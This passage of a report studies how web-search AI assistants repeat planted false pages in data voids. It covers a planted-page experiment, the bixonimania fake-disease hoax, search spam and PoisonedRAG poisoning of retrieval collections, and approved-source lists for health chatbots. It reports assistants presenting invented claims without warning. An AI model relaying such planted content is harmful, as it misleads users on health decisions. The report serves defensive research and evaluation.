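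ChatGPT-5.2 wrote the pages and two researchers checked them. Each page contained distinctive invented details, such as the name of a study that never took place. A model that repeated one of these details was very unlikely to have learned it in training, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of comparing live search results. Before publishing the pages, the team asked ChatGPT about 23 of the topics, and 17 of the answers denied the invented claim or term. The other six related it to something real, and three of those added unsupported claims.

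The researchers then asked three assistants about each of the 56 topics in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 responses. They ran these tests in 2026 on ChatGPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

| What happened to the planted page | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited (content and link) | 144 | 28.6% |
| Used (content without a link) | 5 | 1.0% |
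| Listed (link only) | 7 | 1.4% |
| Absent | 348 | 69.0% |

The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, and Guerra and colleagues count all of these as successes for an attacker. They include seven responses that only linked to the page and, more importantly, responses that cited it but cast doubt on it. Of the 149 responses that cited or used a page, 40 (26.8%) included some kind of warning, such as a remark that no other source confirmed the claim. The other 109, about 22% of all responses, presented the invented material without reservation. That 22% is a better estimate of how often the assistants were misled.

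Both figures apply only when somebody has already published a page and the user has picked up its vocabulary, so neither is the share of ordinary questions that go wrong. The results also come from one day, 25 days after the pages went online. Between the last two daily runs, 14% to 18% of the topics changed status, depending on the assistant, and over the last five days 23% to 34% did, so a tester who asks about a topic only once could easily misjudge it.

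### Where the page was published

The team put some of the pages on a domain more than six years old, some on new sites already in Google's index, and some on new sites that search engines had to discover.

| Site | Topics | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 20 | 78.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| New, indexed | 21 | 14.3% | 42.9% | 30.2% | 29.1% |
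| New, left to be discovered | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the bottom row are only partly reassuring. Search engines had probably not found the pages, in which case the assistants never had a chance to accept or reject them. Search engines might miss a seller's month-old website today and find it next week.

Guerra and colleagues found no clear overall difference between the three assistants, but the table shows large differences by type of site that cancel out. Gemini repeated or linked to pages on the established site twice as often as ChatGPT did, but pages on new indexed sites a third as often. For ChatGPT, an established site brought no advantage. Their statistical model estimated one overall effect for each assistant and one for each type of site, so it could not detect this pattern. Gemini searches through Google, whose ranking may favour older sites, though the experiment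 did not test that explanation.

The choice of search system seems to affect which bad pages get through, even if the total is about the same. Developers therefore shouldn't conclude from the overall result that the choice makes no difference.

### What the statistics compare

Guerra and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, and reported the results as odds ratios. Each ratio compares the odds at one level of a factor with the average over all its levels. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a planted page has a 20% chance of appearing, its odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The odds ratio of 3.57 for breaking news would raise those odds to 0.89, a 47% chance. The ratio of 0.29 for loaded questions would lower them to 0.07, a chance of about 7%.

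The kind of site had the strongest effect, followed by the kind of data void. The table gives two adjusted odds ratios and the raw share of responses in which the page appeared, counted from the study's list of topics.

| Kind of data void | Page appeared | Odds ratio for appearing | Odds ratio for carrying a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 49% | 3.57 | 2.06 |
| Strategic new term | 33% | 1.19 | 0.92 |
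| Outdated term | 29% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Fragmented concept | 27% | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Loaded question | 19% | 0.29 | 1.62 |

The ratios for appearing differ clearly from 1 only for breaking news and loaded questions, and the ratios for warnings only for breaking news and outdated terms. Pages tied to a news event were therefore the most likely to get through and among the most likely to come with a caveat, perhaps because it is natural to describe news as "not yet confirmed". Pages built on outdated terms got through less often, but the assistants seldom questioned them. That is a concern in medicine, where old names for diseases survive in family histories and school files.

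After accounting for the six measured factors, about 37% of the remaining variation came from unexplained differences between topics. For example, of two claims on the established site, one about green jackets at an AI summit appeared in all nine of its responses, while one about the return of infrared file transfer between phones appeared in none. The experiment is therefore closer to a sample of 56 topics than to one of 504 responses, and some of the reported ranges look too narrow. Guerra and colleagues put the odds ratio for loaded questions between 0.18 and 0.45. There were only 11 loaded topics, and allowing for the spread between topics would widen the range to roughly 0.14 to 0.60. Loaded questions would still do worse than average, but the evidence for this would be weaker.

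The team also tested whether three factors with unclear results could still have large effects. They ruled out a doubling or halving of the odds for the choice of assistant, the user's tone, and a set of page-writing techniques meant to attract AI citations. Pages with the techniques did slightly worse, if anything (odds ratio 0.91), but only ten pages lacked them, so smaller effects are still possible. It makes sense that writing style would matter little in a data void, since a page there has no competitors.

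### Are loaded questions the weakest point?

In the planted-page experiment, loaded questions were the hardest for an attacker to exploit. They had looked like the obvious danger in earlier evidence, such as the "engineered famine" searches and GPT-4.1's answers to misleadingly worded health questions.

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A planted-page test checks only whether that one page appears. If asked why doctors are hiding a cure, an assistant could ignore the planted page and still give a bad answer by drawing on another campaigner's site or accepting the question's premise. Guerra and colleagues hypothesize that loaded wording may trigger an assistant's safeguards.

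The choice of topics also matters. The team rejected conspiracy theories that overlapped with harmful ones already in circulation, such as claims about hidden side effects of vaccines. This was responsible, but it excluded the loaded health questions that worried parents are most likely to ask. Among the remaining topics, a claim that governments use 5G masts to move people to the countryside never got through, even from the established site. Four loaded topics did get through, and three of them were about business, including a claim that companies set marketing budgets by how excited their teams feel. An assistant may be more likely to reject 5G conspiracy theories than dull claims about marketing.

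Only one loaded topic, a claim that doctors' popularity influences reviews of patients' medication, was clearly about health. Its page was on one of the undiscovered sites, where nothing succeeded, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about loaded health questions.

The experiment suggests that a test set made up mainly of loaded questions would miss a good part of the problem. "Is Ulvexa safe for my child?" is a fair question, and its nearest equivalent in the experiment, the strategic new terms, got through in a third of responses. A health test set should also include more questions about news. A parent might ask about a treatment announced at a conference that morning, and there may be no independent page about it for days.

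### The health topics

Ten of the 56 topics are clearly about health, going by their descriptions. Each received nine responses.

| Invented topic | Kind of data void | Responses with the page |
|---|---|---|
| A hair tool that cures headaches | Breaking news | 8 |
| Informed consent under an unfamiliar name | Fragmented concept | 6 |
| "Dropsy" and low-sodium meal kits | Outdated term | 6 |
| "Microbiome Boost Therapy" for gut health | Strategic new term | 5 |
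| Insurance linked to brain-computer interfaces | Strategic new term | 4 |
| A drug that visibly reverses ageing | Breaking news | 3 |
| Health data rights under an unfamiliar name | Fragmented concept | 1 |
| "Consumption" (tuberculosis) in workplace policies | Outdated term | 0 |
| "Ague" (malaria-like fever) on travel vaccination certificates | Outdated term | 0 |
| Medication reviews and doctors' popularity | Loaded question | 0 |

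The planted pages appeared in 33 of 90 responses on health topics (37%), compared with 31% across all subjects. Excluding undiscovered sites, which held the last two health topics, the figures are 46% for health and 42% overall. Before adjustment, health topics were evidently no safer than the rest. The adjusted odds ratio for health is 0.85, with a range from 0.58 to 1.23, so the data are consistent with anything from moderately lower odds than average to slightly higher ones. For health, "no clear effect of subject" means that ten topics are too few to tell whether there is an effect.

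Several of these topics have more to do with law or insurance than with medicine. Only three concern supposed treatments for the body: the hair tool, the gut therapy and the anti-ageing drug. The pages about these three appeared in 16 of 27 responses (59%), a striking share but from a tiny sample.

None of the pages recommended a drug or gave advice a reader could act on. The team dropped one health topic because it promoted an invented regimen that might have hurt somebody. An experiment with safe pages can't show whether an assistant would be more careful with a dose for a four-year-old than with a hair tool.

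Guerra and colleagues also can't tell how much of the 31% is due to the data void, because they didn't plant pages on well-covered topics for comparison. Topics differ so much, even within data voids, that a fair comparison would have to keep the subject nearly constant. It would also mean planting falsehoods about subjects such as vaccine efficacy. The team did not measure whether anyone believed or acted on an answer, since the "users" were prompts the team wrote.

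### Which answers carried a warning

The user's tone had little effect on whether a page appeared, but it clearly affected whether a warning came with it. Combining the two sets of counts shows how often each tone and each assistant produced the worst outcome, which was invented content with no warning.

| | Page appeared | Warning, if cited or used | Cited or used without warning, share of all responses |
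|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 31.0% | 16.0% | 25.0% |
| Excited tone | 33.9% | 25.5% | 24.4% |
| Sceptical tone | 28.0% | 40.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemini | 33.3% | 17.9% | 27.4% |
| ChatGPT | 29.8% | 33.3% | 17.9% |
| Sonar Pro | 29.8% | 31.3% | 19.6% |

Guerra and colleagues conclude that users could not reliably protect themselves by changing assistant or sounding doubtful. Scepticism looks more useful on the combined measure, where it cut the rate of repetition without a warning from 25.0% to 15.5%. The team did not test that drop for significance, and 15.5% is still a poor result for someone who has already expressed doubt. They did test Gemini's lower rate of warnings, which was statistically significant.

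Even a brief comment that a site was "not an official source" counted as a warning, and the experiment did not test whether readers would notice it. The neutral question, the one most people would ask, drew the fewest warnings.

Two other variations tested what happens when a user knows more of the page's story. Adding two extra phrases from the page to the neutral question raised the page's appearance rate from 31.0% to 38.7%. Asking the assistant to look for newer discussions instead raised it to 33.9%, with no change for ChatGPT. The differences are small and were not tested for significance, but they agree with the earlier finding that narrow questions full of a source's details tend to lead back to that source.

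These results came from a single planted page per topic. The Ulvexa seller has three pages, which an assistant might take as corroborating one another. Guerra and colleagues therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on what a determined campaign could achieve.

### Bixonimania

The best-known planted health claim is an invented illness called bixonimania. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up to teach students where language models get their information. The illness supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes and pinkish eyelids, and supposedly came from exposure to blue light from screens. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report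 in Nature.

The preprints were full of jokes. In *Bixonimania* (2024), a supposed randomised trial, the participants are "fifty made-up individuals" and the funding comes from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". More subtly, the paper sorts patients into skin types Q and Z on a scale that has only types I to VI. It gives blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. Its reference list includes articles on bixonimania from 2023, before the team had published the word.

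A person who read the whole paper would almost certainly notice these signs. The abstract includes the odd skin types and the wrong wavelengths but not the admission that the participants are made up, so a system that retrieved only the abstract would have missed the clearest signs.

Nature reported that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the illness and others asked about eyelid discoloration due to blue light, and both kinds give the assistant a strong hint.

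At first, describing symptoms alone was not enough to make a chatbot suggest bixonimania. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says a chatbot would begin with conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. Someone with sore eyes would probably have heard about several real conditions first.

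#### Training or search?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data. She wanted to show students how a claim could travel from the web through the Common Crawl archive into a chatbot. She thought some kind of filter would stop the preprints and was surprised that none did. She also mentions that chatbots now take in information from the live web.

The dates suggest that the early answers came from web search rather than training data. The first blog post went up in mid-March 2024, the first preprint in late April and the second in May. Copilot and Gemini were describing the illness in April, and developers usually need more than a few weeks to collect web pages, train a model on them and release it. Later answers could have come from either source, because by then the pages had been online long enough to enter training data. None of the accounts describes checking this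 by asking the same question with search turned off.

The bixonimania case also had no fixed list of questions and no count of answers that left the term out, so it gives no rate to compare with the 31% in the planted-page experiment. It is useful because it involved a false diagnosis, which someone with sore eyes might act on, whereas Guerra and colleagues avoided actionable medical claims. It also ran for two years, compared with 25 days for the experiment.

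#### A real paper repeats the claim

During those two years, the claim got into the medical literature. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India for *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. In their discussion, they described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition, linked to blue light, and gave a reference for it. None of their own data concerned bixonimania, but they did find that patients with more severe dark circles spent longer at screens, which may have made the idea seem plausible.

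The journal Cureus published the paper in November 2024 and retracted it in March 2026. Between those dates, an assistant that searched for the illness could have found a peer-reviewed article by named dermatologists who weren't selling anything. That article would pass most checklists for a reliable source. Osmanovic Thunström believes it made the chatbots treat the illness as more credible, though nobody compared their answers from before and after it was published.

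Anyone counting the reliable pages about bixonimania would have seen the count rise from zero to one, but that one page was wrong. They could have discovered the error only by following its reference back to a preprint that contained jokes about Starfleet.

#### How the answers changed

Several assistants began correcting their answers after Nature published its report. Three days after the report, the preprint server withdrew the trial, credited to the fictional authors Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), because of "fabricated and non-authentic content". The illness now has a Wikipedia page, as Smithsonian magazine notes, and anyone who searches for it will find articles about the hoax.

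The publicity filled the data void, so an assistant that searches the web could improve without any retraining, although the companies may also have intervened directly. Nobody can repeat the experiment with the same word, because a planted topic stops working as a test once people write about it. Developers who want to test successive versions of an assistant therefore need a supply of unused topics.

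### Search spam and poisoned collections

Assistants resist some kinds of manipulation. Search spam, or "black-hat" search optimisation, uses tricks that break a search engine's rules to push a page up the results. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI search engines are resilient to it. A preliminary test by Guerra and colleagues, which examined the pages ChatGPT retrieved for difficult research questions in September and October 2025, also suggests some resistance. Pages with unnaturally frequent repetition of search terms had 63% lower odds of retrieval, though the range is wide, from 3% to 86% lower.

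These findings are consistent with the 31%. Spam has features that a filter can recognise, and it usually has to displace better pages on a subject that many sites cover. The planted pages contained no tricks or hidden instructions and had few or no competitors. A spam filter is useful, but it would find nothing to flag in the Ulvexa shop, which has a tidy FAQ page and ordinary prose.

Researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks on the language models that many organisations connect to a closed collection, such as a hospital's library of guidelines, instead of the open web. In *PoisonedRAG*, an influential version of this attack, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) added five false texts for each target question to a collection of millions. Models of that period, such as PaLM 2, then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

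That rate is not comparable to the 31%. In *PoisonedRAG*, the false texts were already in the collection, and the attacker had written them for one particular question and answer. Anyone can publish on the open web, but a page still has to be found, indexed, ranked and selected, and the 15 pages on undiscovered sites were never found. The *PoisonedRAG* rate also counts false answers, while the 31% counts appearances of a page, including those with a warning.

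Amirshahi and colleagues found a similar weakness on medical questions in their test, described earlier, with a collection made up mostly of adversarial pages. A closed collection therefore protects users only as well as its owner controls what goes into it. An outsider would need access to a hospital's library to poison it, but the Ulvexa seller can plant pages on the open web with only a website.

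The data void also weakens some defences that researchers have proposed for closed collections. Guerra and colleagues point out that methods that compare several independent documents can do little when there is only one.

### The ethics of planting false health pages

Anyone can read a planted page, including people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Guerra and colleagues tried to keep the risk low by choosing harmless claims, using fictional people and organisations, and not promoting the pages. They took the pages offline when the experiment ended, and switched off the setting that lets OpenAI train on their conversations.

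That setting covers only the conversations. Ten days after launch, AI companies' crawlers had already visited the pages on the established site, and taking a page down does not delete copies that other people have made. The invented "Microbiome Boost Therapy" could still turn up in a future training set, and the researchers can no longer prevent that. The chance of harm seems small because the claims were mild.

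The bixonimania experiment was less well contained. Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients beforehand, chose a minor complaint and filled the papers with warnings to readers. Even so, the trial stayed on the preprint server from May 2024 to April 2026, and real researchers cited the invented illness. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the case as one that caused harm because false information could lead to anxiety or unsuitable health decisions. It does not identify anyone who was harmed. Still, two years is a long time to leave a false disease where doctors look for research, and a fixed removal date would have prevented at least some of the damage to the literature.

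Guerra and colleagues did not label their pages as fictional, since a label might have led the assistants to reject them. But the bixonimania papers contained statements that they were made up, and chatbots repeated the claim anyway. Researchers may therefore be able to protect human readers with a plain notice on the page and still learn something from the test. The result would mean something different, though, because an assistant that repeats a labelled page has missed a warning as well as relied on a single source.

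Publishing the methods could also help people who want to deceive, because the findings show which pages get through. Guerra and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT's website passed detailed records of its searches to the user's browser, and they reported this to OpenAI before submitting their paper. OpenAI replied that it exposed some of the records intentionally and was removing internal fields that it had exposed by mistake. The records are also useful to honest auditors, who need to know which searches the assistant ran and which pages it retrieved.

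Developers who control their assistant's search tool can avoid the problem by testing in private, with an invented page in the fixed set described earlier. That page can include realistic doses and treatment claims that would be indefensible on a public site. A private test can't show whether a search engine would have found and ranked the page. Testers need the open web for that, but they can use a harmless page about aircraft paint.

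## Restricting the assistant to approved sources

The most direct defence against the Ulvexa seller's pages is to stop the assistant from reading them. An approved list, or whitelist, is a fixed set of the only sites or documents the assistant may use. It blocks search spam, planted pages and ordinary sales pages without the developer having to recognise them. However, the developer has to choose what goes on the list, and the listed sources won't cover many of the questions where bad pages do most harm.

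### Sites, sections or documents

Approving whole sites takes the least work. *SePA* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) describes an experimental health coach for student athletes that searches only 35 domains, including professional societies, major medical centres and PubMed. The assistant can use new pages on those sites immediately, but it can also use pages that nobody has checked. A developer who approved *Il Fatto Quotidiano* for its reporting would also have approved the anti-vaccine article in its comment section.

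A narrower rule might admit a hospital's patient leaflets but exclude its press releases and the pages advertising its services. This works as long as the site keeps the leaflets under their own web address, and a redesign can break the rule without anyone noticing.

Approving documents one by one gives the most control, since a reviewer can check each one's author, date and evidence. But if a review takes 15 minutes and every document needs one each year, a library of 4,000 documents takes 1,000 hours of work a year.

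### Criteria for approving a source

Developers who don't want to write their own criteria for choosing sources often start with those of the US National Academy of Medicine, which launched a project on source credibility in March 2021. The resulting paper, *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*, gives three principles. A credible source is science-based, meaning its information agrees with the best evidence available at the time. It is objective, meaning it limits the influence of money and other conflicts of interest. It is also transparent and accountable, so it discloses its conflicts, errors and the limits of its information.

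The Ulvexa shop fails on objectivity. A hospital that describes an operation it also sells is harder to judge. It may manage its conflict of interest well enough to satisfy the Academy, but a strict rule against selling the treatment under discussion would exclude the page. One workable compromise is to approve the hospital in general but exclude its page about a treatment it sells if an independent page covers that treatment.

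The principles judge organisations, and a credible organisation can still publish a bad page. A follow-up paper, *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media Phase 2*, acknowledges that platforms may have to assess content as well as sources. It also extends the work to for-profit companies, individuals and nonprofit groups without accreditation. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS, 2022) reports that Google and YouTube supported both phases, so a company that needed such criteria helped to pay for them. Becker's Hospital Review's *WHO, NAM help social media platforms identify credible health sources* reports that the Academy and the World Health Organization (WHO) later met 40 technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and TikTok. A WHO official encouraged all platforms to build the principles into their policies and enforcement.

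### Before the search, after it, or at citation

SePA applies its list before the search. It rewrites the athlete's question to include details such as age, sport and predicted muscle soreness, then sends it to a version of Google that searches only the 35 domains. The system ranks the pages it finds, selects the most relevant passages and instructs the model to cite every factual claim. The risk is that a search of reliable sites usually returns something, even when nothing fits. A question about Ulvexa, for example, could return the hospital's page on vitamins for toddlers.

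Another option is to search the whole web and discard the unapproved results. In the invented Ulvexa search, this would remove eight of the ten pages and leave two that don't answer the question. The developer can see what the filter removed, which is a useful sign of a data void. But an approved page ranked 40th won't reach the model unless the assistant retrieves at least 40 results.

Filtering only the citations is the worst choice. By then the model has already read a shop's page, for example, and hiding the link means the answer still draws on that page but readers can't see that it was a source.

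Consumer Reports suggests that users apply a version of this restriction themselves by telling the chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. This is free and may improve the sources, but it doesn't block other sources. Users can check whether the links comply, but they can't tell whether an unlinked sentence came from somewhere else.

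### Assistants with curated or licensed content

Microsoft opened a waitlist for Copilot Health, the health section of its assistant, to US adults on 12 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Microsoft AI's *Introducing Copilot Health* attributes better answers to "elevating information from credible health organizations across 50 countries", which the company's clinical team checked using the Academy's principles. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* says Copilot's health answers draw on "thousands" of sources.

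According to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, the assistant "prioritizes referencing" credible organisations. This is a preference rather than a closed list. It should work well for a question about honey and babies, because it can put health services above a recipe blog. For Ulvexa there is no credible organisation to prefer, so the shop could still supply the answer unless another rule intervenes.

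Copilot also displays answer cards written by experts at Harvard Health. Microsoft was to pay Harvard a licensing fee for its consumer health content, according to *Microsoft Partners With Harvard Medical School to Enhance Copilot's Health Information Capabilities*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors, has licensed articles from publishers including the New England Journal of Medicine. A licence can give an assistant the full text of an article instead of just the abstract, and it makes a named publisher responsible for that text. But the list of approved sources then depends on which publishers agreed to a licence, as well as on which are reliable.

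OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, according to Perrone's Associated Press article *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*. Perrone's later article, *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (2026), says that OpenAI and Anthropic train the models behind their health chatbots on thousands of peer-reviewed papers and professional guidelines. This training affects the information stored in a model but doesn't restrict which pages the model can retrieve.

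#### How much a list improves answers

Ozolcer and Bae tested SePA with GPT-4o. A psychology professor and three sports coaches at the researchers' university compared its answers to ten questions, such as "How do I reduce stress?", with answers from the same system without web search. They didn't know which version wrote which answer. They preferred the searching version in 26 of 40 comparisons, which is borderline evidence (p = 0.05 on a one-tailed test). We infer from the agreement scores for each question that the searching version won on five or six questions, tied on two, and lost on two or three. Its median response time was 19.7 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds without search.

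This experiment compared searching approved sites with not searching at all, so it can't show what the list contributed. A search of the open web might have done just as well on questions about muscle recovery. Ozolcer and Bae also cite a study in which retrieval cut unsupported claims in clinical guidance from 23% to 4%, and another in which GPT-4 with unrestricted web search made unsupported statements 30% of the time. The two studies set different tasks, so the gap between 4% and 30% doesn't measure the benefit of restricting sources.

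Amirshahi and colleagues' fixed-page tests from September 2025 give a better estimate. Replacing a harmful page with a helpful one raised GPT-5's accuracy on general health questions by about 55 percentage points, and removing the harmful page without replacing it raised accuracy by about 38. In a data void, a list of approved sources can achieve only the smaller gain. The gain may be even smaller for Ulvexa, because the tests used known treatments.

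### Trading coverage for purity

Coverage is the share of questions that at least one approved page answers. Purity is the share of answers that cite no unreliable page. Suppose a tester asks an assistant 1,000 questions, 900 on everyday subjects and 100 on niche ones such as new supplements and rare disorders. The numbers below are invented.

| | Everyday | Niche | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
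| Open web: answers citing an unreliable page | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Approved list: answers citing an unreliable page | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Approved list: questions no approved page answers | 27 | 60 | 87 |

The list cuts bad citations by 92%, from 140 to 11, but leaves 87 questions (8.7%) unanswered. Niche questions make up a tenth of the test but 69% of the unanswered questions. With the list, the assistant leaves 60% of niche questions unanswered, compared with 3% of everyday ones, so a developer who tested only everyday questions would not discover the higher rate.

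Real lists should show the same pattern, because a list of reliable sites can't contain pages that nobody has written. A short list also creates gaps by leaving out sites that have good pages. A developer can tell the two kinds of gap apart by searching the open web for each unanswered question and reading the results. If a good page turns up, the developer can add its site; otherwise, someone has to write one.

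How the assistant handles the 87 questions matters as much as the list itself. If the model answers from memory and is wrong on 40% of the 60 niche questions, it produces 24 false answers with no links. A citation audit would miss all of them, making the restriction look highly successful. The true rate might be lower. When Guerra and colleagues tested ChatGPT before publishing their pages, it made unsupported claims about 13% of the topics, which would mean about eight false answers out of 60. But invented terms are fairly easy to reject, and a model may do worse on an obscure real remedy about which it has partial information. The tester should therefore count false answers across all 1,000 questions, including those answered without citations.

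Falling back on the open web would expose the assistant to the seller's pages again, on the questions where those pages have no competition. If two-thirds of the 60 niche questions then led to an answer citing an unreliable page, the assistant would again give 40 bad citations. The remaining option is to tell the user that the approved sources have no answer, though doing that well is a separate problem.

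A developer can also lengthen the list. Suppose that adding patient organisations and specialist clinics lets the assistant answer 25 more niche questions but brings in eight more bad citations, and that adding health news sites then lets it answer another ten but brings in 15. The first extension looks worthwhile, but the second doesn't unless the extra bad citations are about low-risk subjects. Because a wrong dose matters more than poor advice about sleep, a developer could keep a strict list for medicines, pregnancy and children, and a longer one for everything else.

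### Bad pages on good sites, good pages on missing ones

Some respectable sites publish work that nobody has reviewed. Approving a whole preprint server would have admitted the bixonimania trial along with thousands of genuine papers. Restricting the list to peer-reviewed journals would have excluded the preprint but admitted the Cureus article that repeated the claim, at least until the journal retracted it.

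Official sites have the same weakness. The US Department of Health and Human Services put a nutrition chatbot on its site realfood.gov, and 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* describes the chatbot's answers. Search engines don't normally index a chatbot's replies, so they would probably not reach another assistant. But a developer who approves every government address is also trusting whatever software a department puts there.

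Approval can also go out of date. A page from a reputable institution could state a dose that was standard when the page was written, such as the much larger vitamin K doses of the 1950s. An expiry date for each approved page would catch some of these outdated pages. Rejections need reviewing too, because authors can change their minds, as Joseph Mercola did about the vitamin K injection.

Approved sources are likely to cover rare diseases and smaller languages least. For a condition with a few hundred known patients, the only readable page may belong to a small association with no accreditation, a kind of organisation that the Academy considered only in its second phase. In languages other than English, a list applied before the search could help where government pages rank too low to be seen, as may have happened in Arif and colleagues' French, Italian and Portuguese searches, but it would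 not help where no approved body has written about the subject in that language. The assistant could translate an English page, but brand names, available products and vaccination schedules differ between countries. Copilot Health drew on organisations in 50 countries from the start, but Microsoft launched it in English and planned to add other languages later.

Strict lists can also exclude accurate information that institutions haven't published yet. Patients coined the name "long COVID" in 2020 and described lasting symptoms before most health agencies had pages about them. An assistant limited to agencies and journals would have had little to tell those patients at first. But the forum post that recommended Ulvexa was also a personal account. A developer might accept patient organisations as sources on what living with an illness is like, but not on whether a treatment works.

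### When an official source changes

For years the CDC's website said studies show "no link" between childhood vaccines and autism. In November 2025 the agency quietly rewrote that language and added false information, which stunned its own scientists, according to National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). KFF Health News says the new page falsely claims that vaccines may cause autism. The CDC is part of the department run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines.

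An approved list doesn't protect against this, because pages are approved by publisher and the publisher was the same. An assistant that drew on the CDC would retrieve the new text and could cite it accurately, so the answer would pass both a grounding check and an audit of source types. Thousands of pages elsewhere explain the evidence, so the subject isn't a data void, but it would effectively be one for an assistant whose approved list had the CDC as its only authority on vaccines.

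Developers can reduce the risk by saving a copy of each approved page and holding any substantial change until a person has reviewed it. The reviewer mainly looks for new evidence behind the change. New trial results are a good reason for an agency to change its advice on a drug, and keeping the old copy would then leave users with outdated advice. When an agency reverses a conclusion based on decades of research, the new page should cite research strong enough to justify the reversal.

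An assistant shouldn't treat a second page on the same site as confirmation of the first. In Pain News Network's *New Autism Guidance on CDC Website Angers Health Experts*, Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a group of more than 320 autism scientists, predicted that a vaccine safety review by people Kennedy had hired would also blame vaccines. If the CDC published such a review, an assistant could find two official documents that agree, both from an organisation under the same leadership.

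In *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, Brown (2026) reports that many pediatricians said they could no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and that some were writing their own guidance.

#### The America.gov chatbot

The White House launched the America.gov chatbot on 29 September 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources, with Google as a technology partner (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). Sources are chosen by who owns them, which is easy to check but doesn't show whether a page is correct.

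Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and published the results on 30 September in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Gounder found that the chatbot got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. When a system restricted to approved sources gives a wrong answer, that is a reason to change the list of sources only if the error is on the cited page.

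Official records can also contradict officials. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) found that the chatbot corrected President Trump's claim that the country was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. The chatbot explained that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. A list of sources that covers many agencies and years of records is harder to manipulate than one web page.

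The operator can still decide which questions the chatbot answers. On launch day it replied that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 election. A day later it declined the same question, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), though it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. Legum reports that the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices in the morning, refused it in the afternoon and was answering it again by the evening. These questions weren't about health, but a parent who got such a refusal about a vaccine couldn't tell whether the approved sources lacked an answer or the operator had intervened. Because the operator can change what the chatbot answers, Gounder's results describe it only as it was at launch.

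### One agency or several

There is a good case for deferring to public health agencies. They employ specialists to review evidence, and drug regulators see trial data that companies never publish. They answer to legislatures and courts, and they don't profit from selling supplements. For some facts, such as whether a regulator has recalled a medicine, the agency's notice is the original source. If a software company overrules an agency, it is making a medical judgement without having been appointed to do so.

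Kennedy has attacked this kind of deference. At a summit on the day America.gov launched, he told the audience that officials who say "Trust the experts" would never dominate Americans again, because AI would let people check medical advice for themselves. Zeke Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, replied in Perrone's article that AI aggregates the medical literature, so its users are getting medical expertise anyway. Emanuel's point holds for an assistant that can read the whole literature but is much weaker for one that can read only what Kennedy's agencies publish.

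The alternative is to require agreement among several independent bodies, such as a national agency, a foreign one and a professional society. If each gives wrong advice on 2% of questions, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong on the same question is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.1%. If the other two copy the agency, the chance is 2% again. A developer therefore has to check whether each body reviewed the evidence itself. An error published under an agency's name may also spread further than other errors. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) notes research suggesting that people can become more willing to share a false claim when it is attributed to an authoritative source.

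Requiring sources to agree reduces coverage further, since many questions have only one reliable page and few have three. Under this rule, a difference in policy can also count as a factual dispute. Two countries may agree that a vaccine is safe but give it to children at different ages because their diseases, budgets and clinics differ. The rule should therefore apply to factual claims, not to schedules.

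New warnings are the hardest case. A single regulator often discovers first that a product is contaminated, and an assistant shouldn't wait for two more to confirm it. But an exception for any official warning would have let through the CDC's autism page, which is also a warning. A narrower exception seems better, in which the assistant immediately passes on a single agency's warning about a particular product, batch or dose and names the agency. When an agency contradicts what other bodies have concluded from a large amount of research, the assistant also reports those bodies' findings. To do so, it needs those bodies on its approved list before the agency changes its page.

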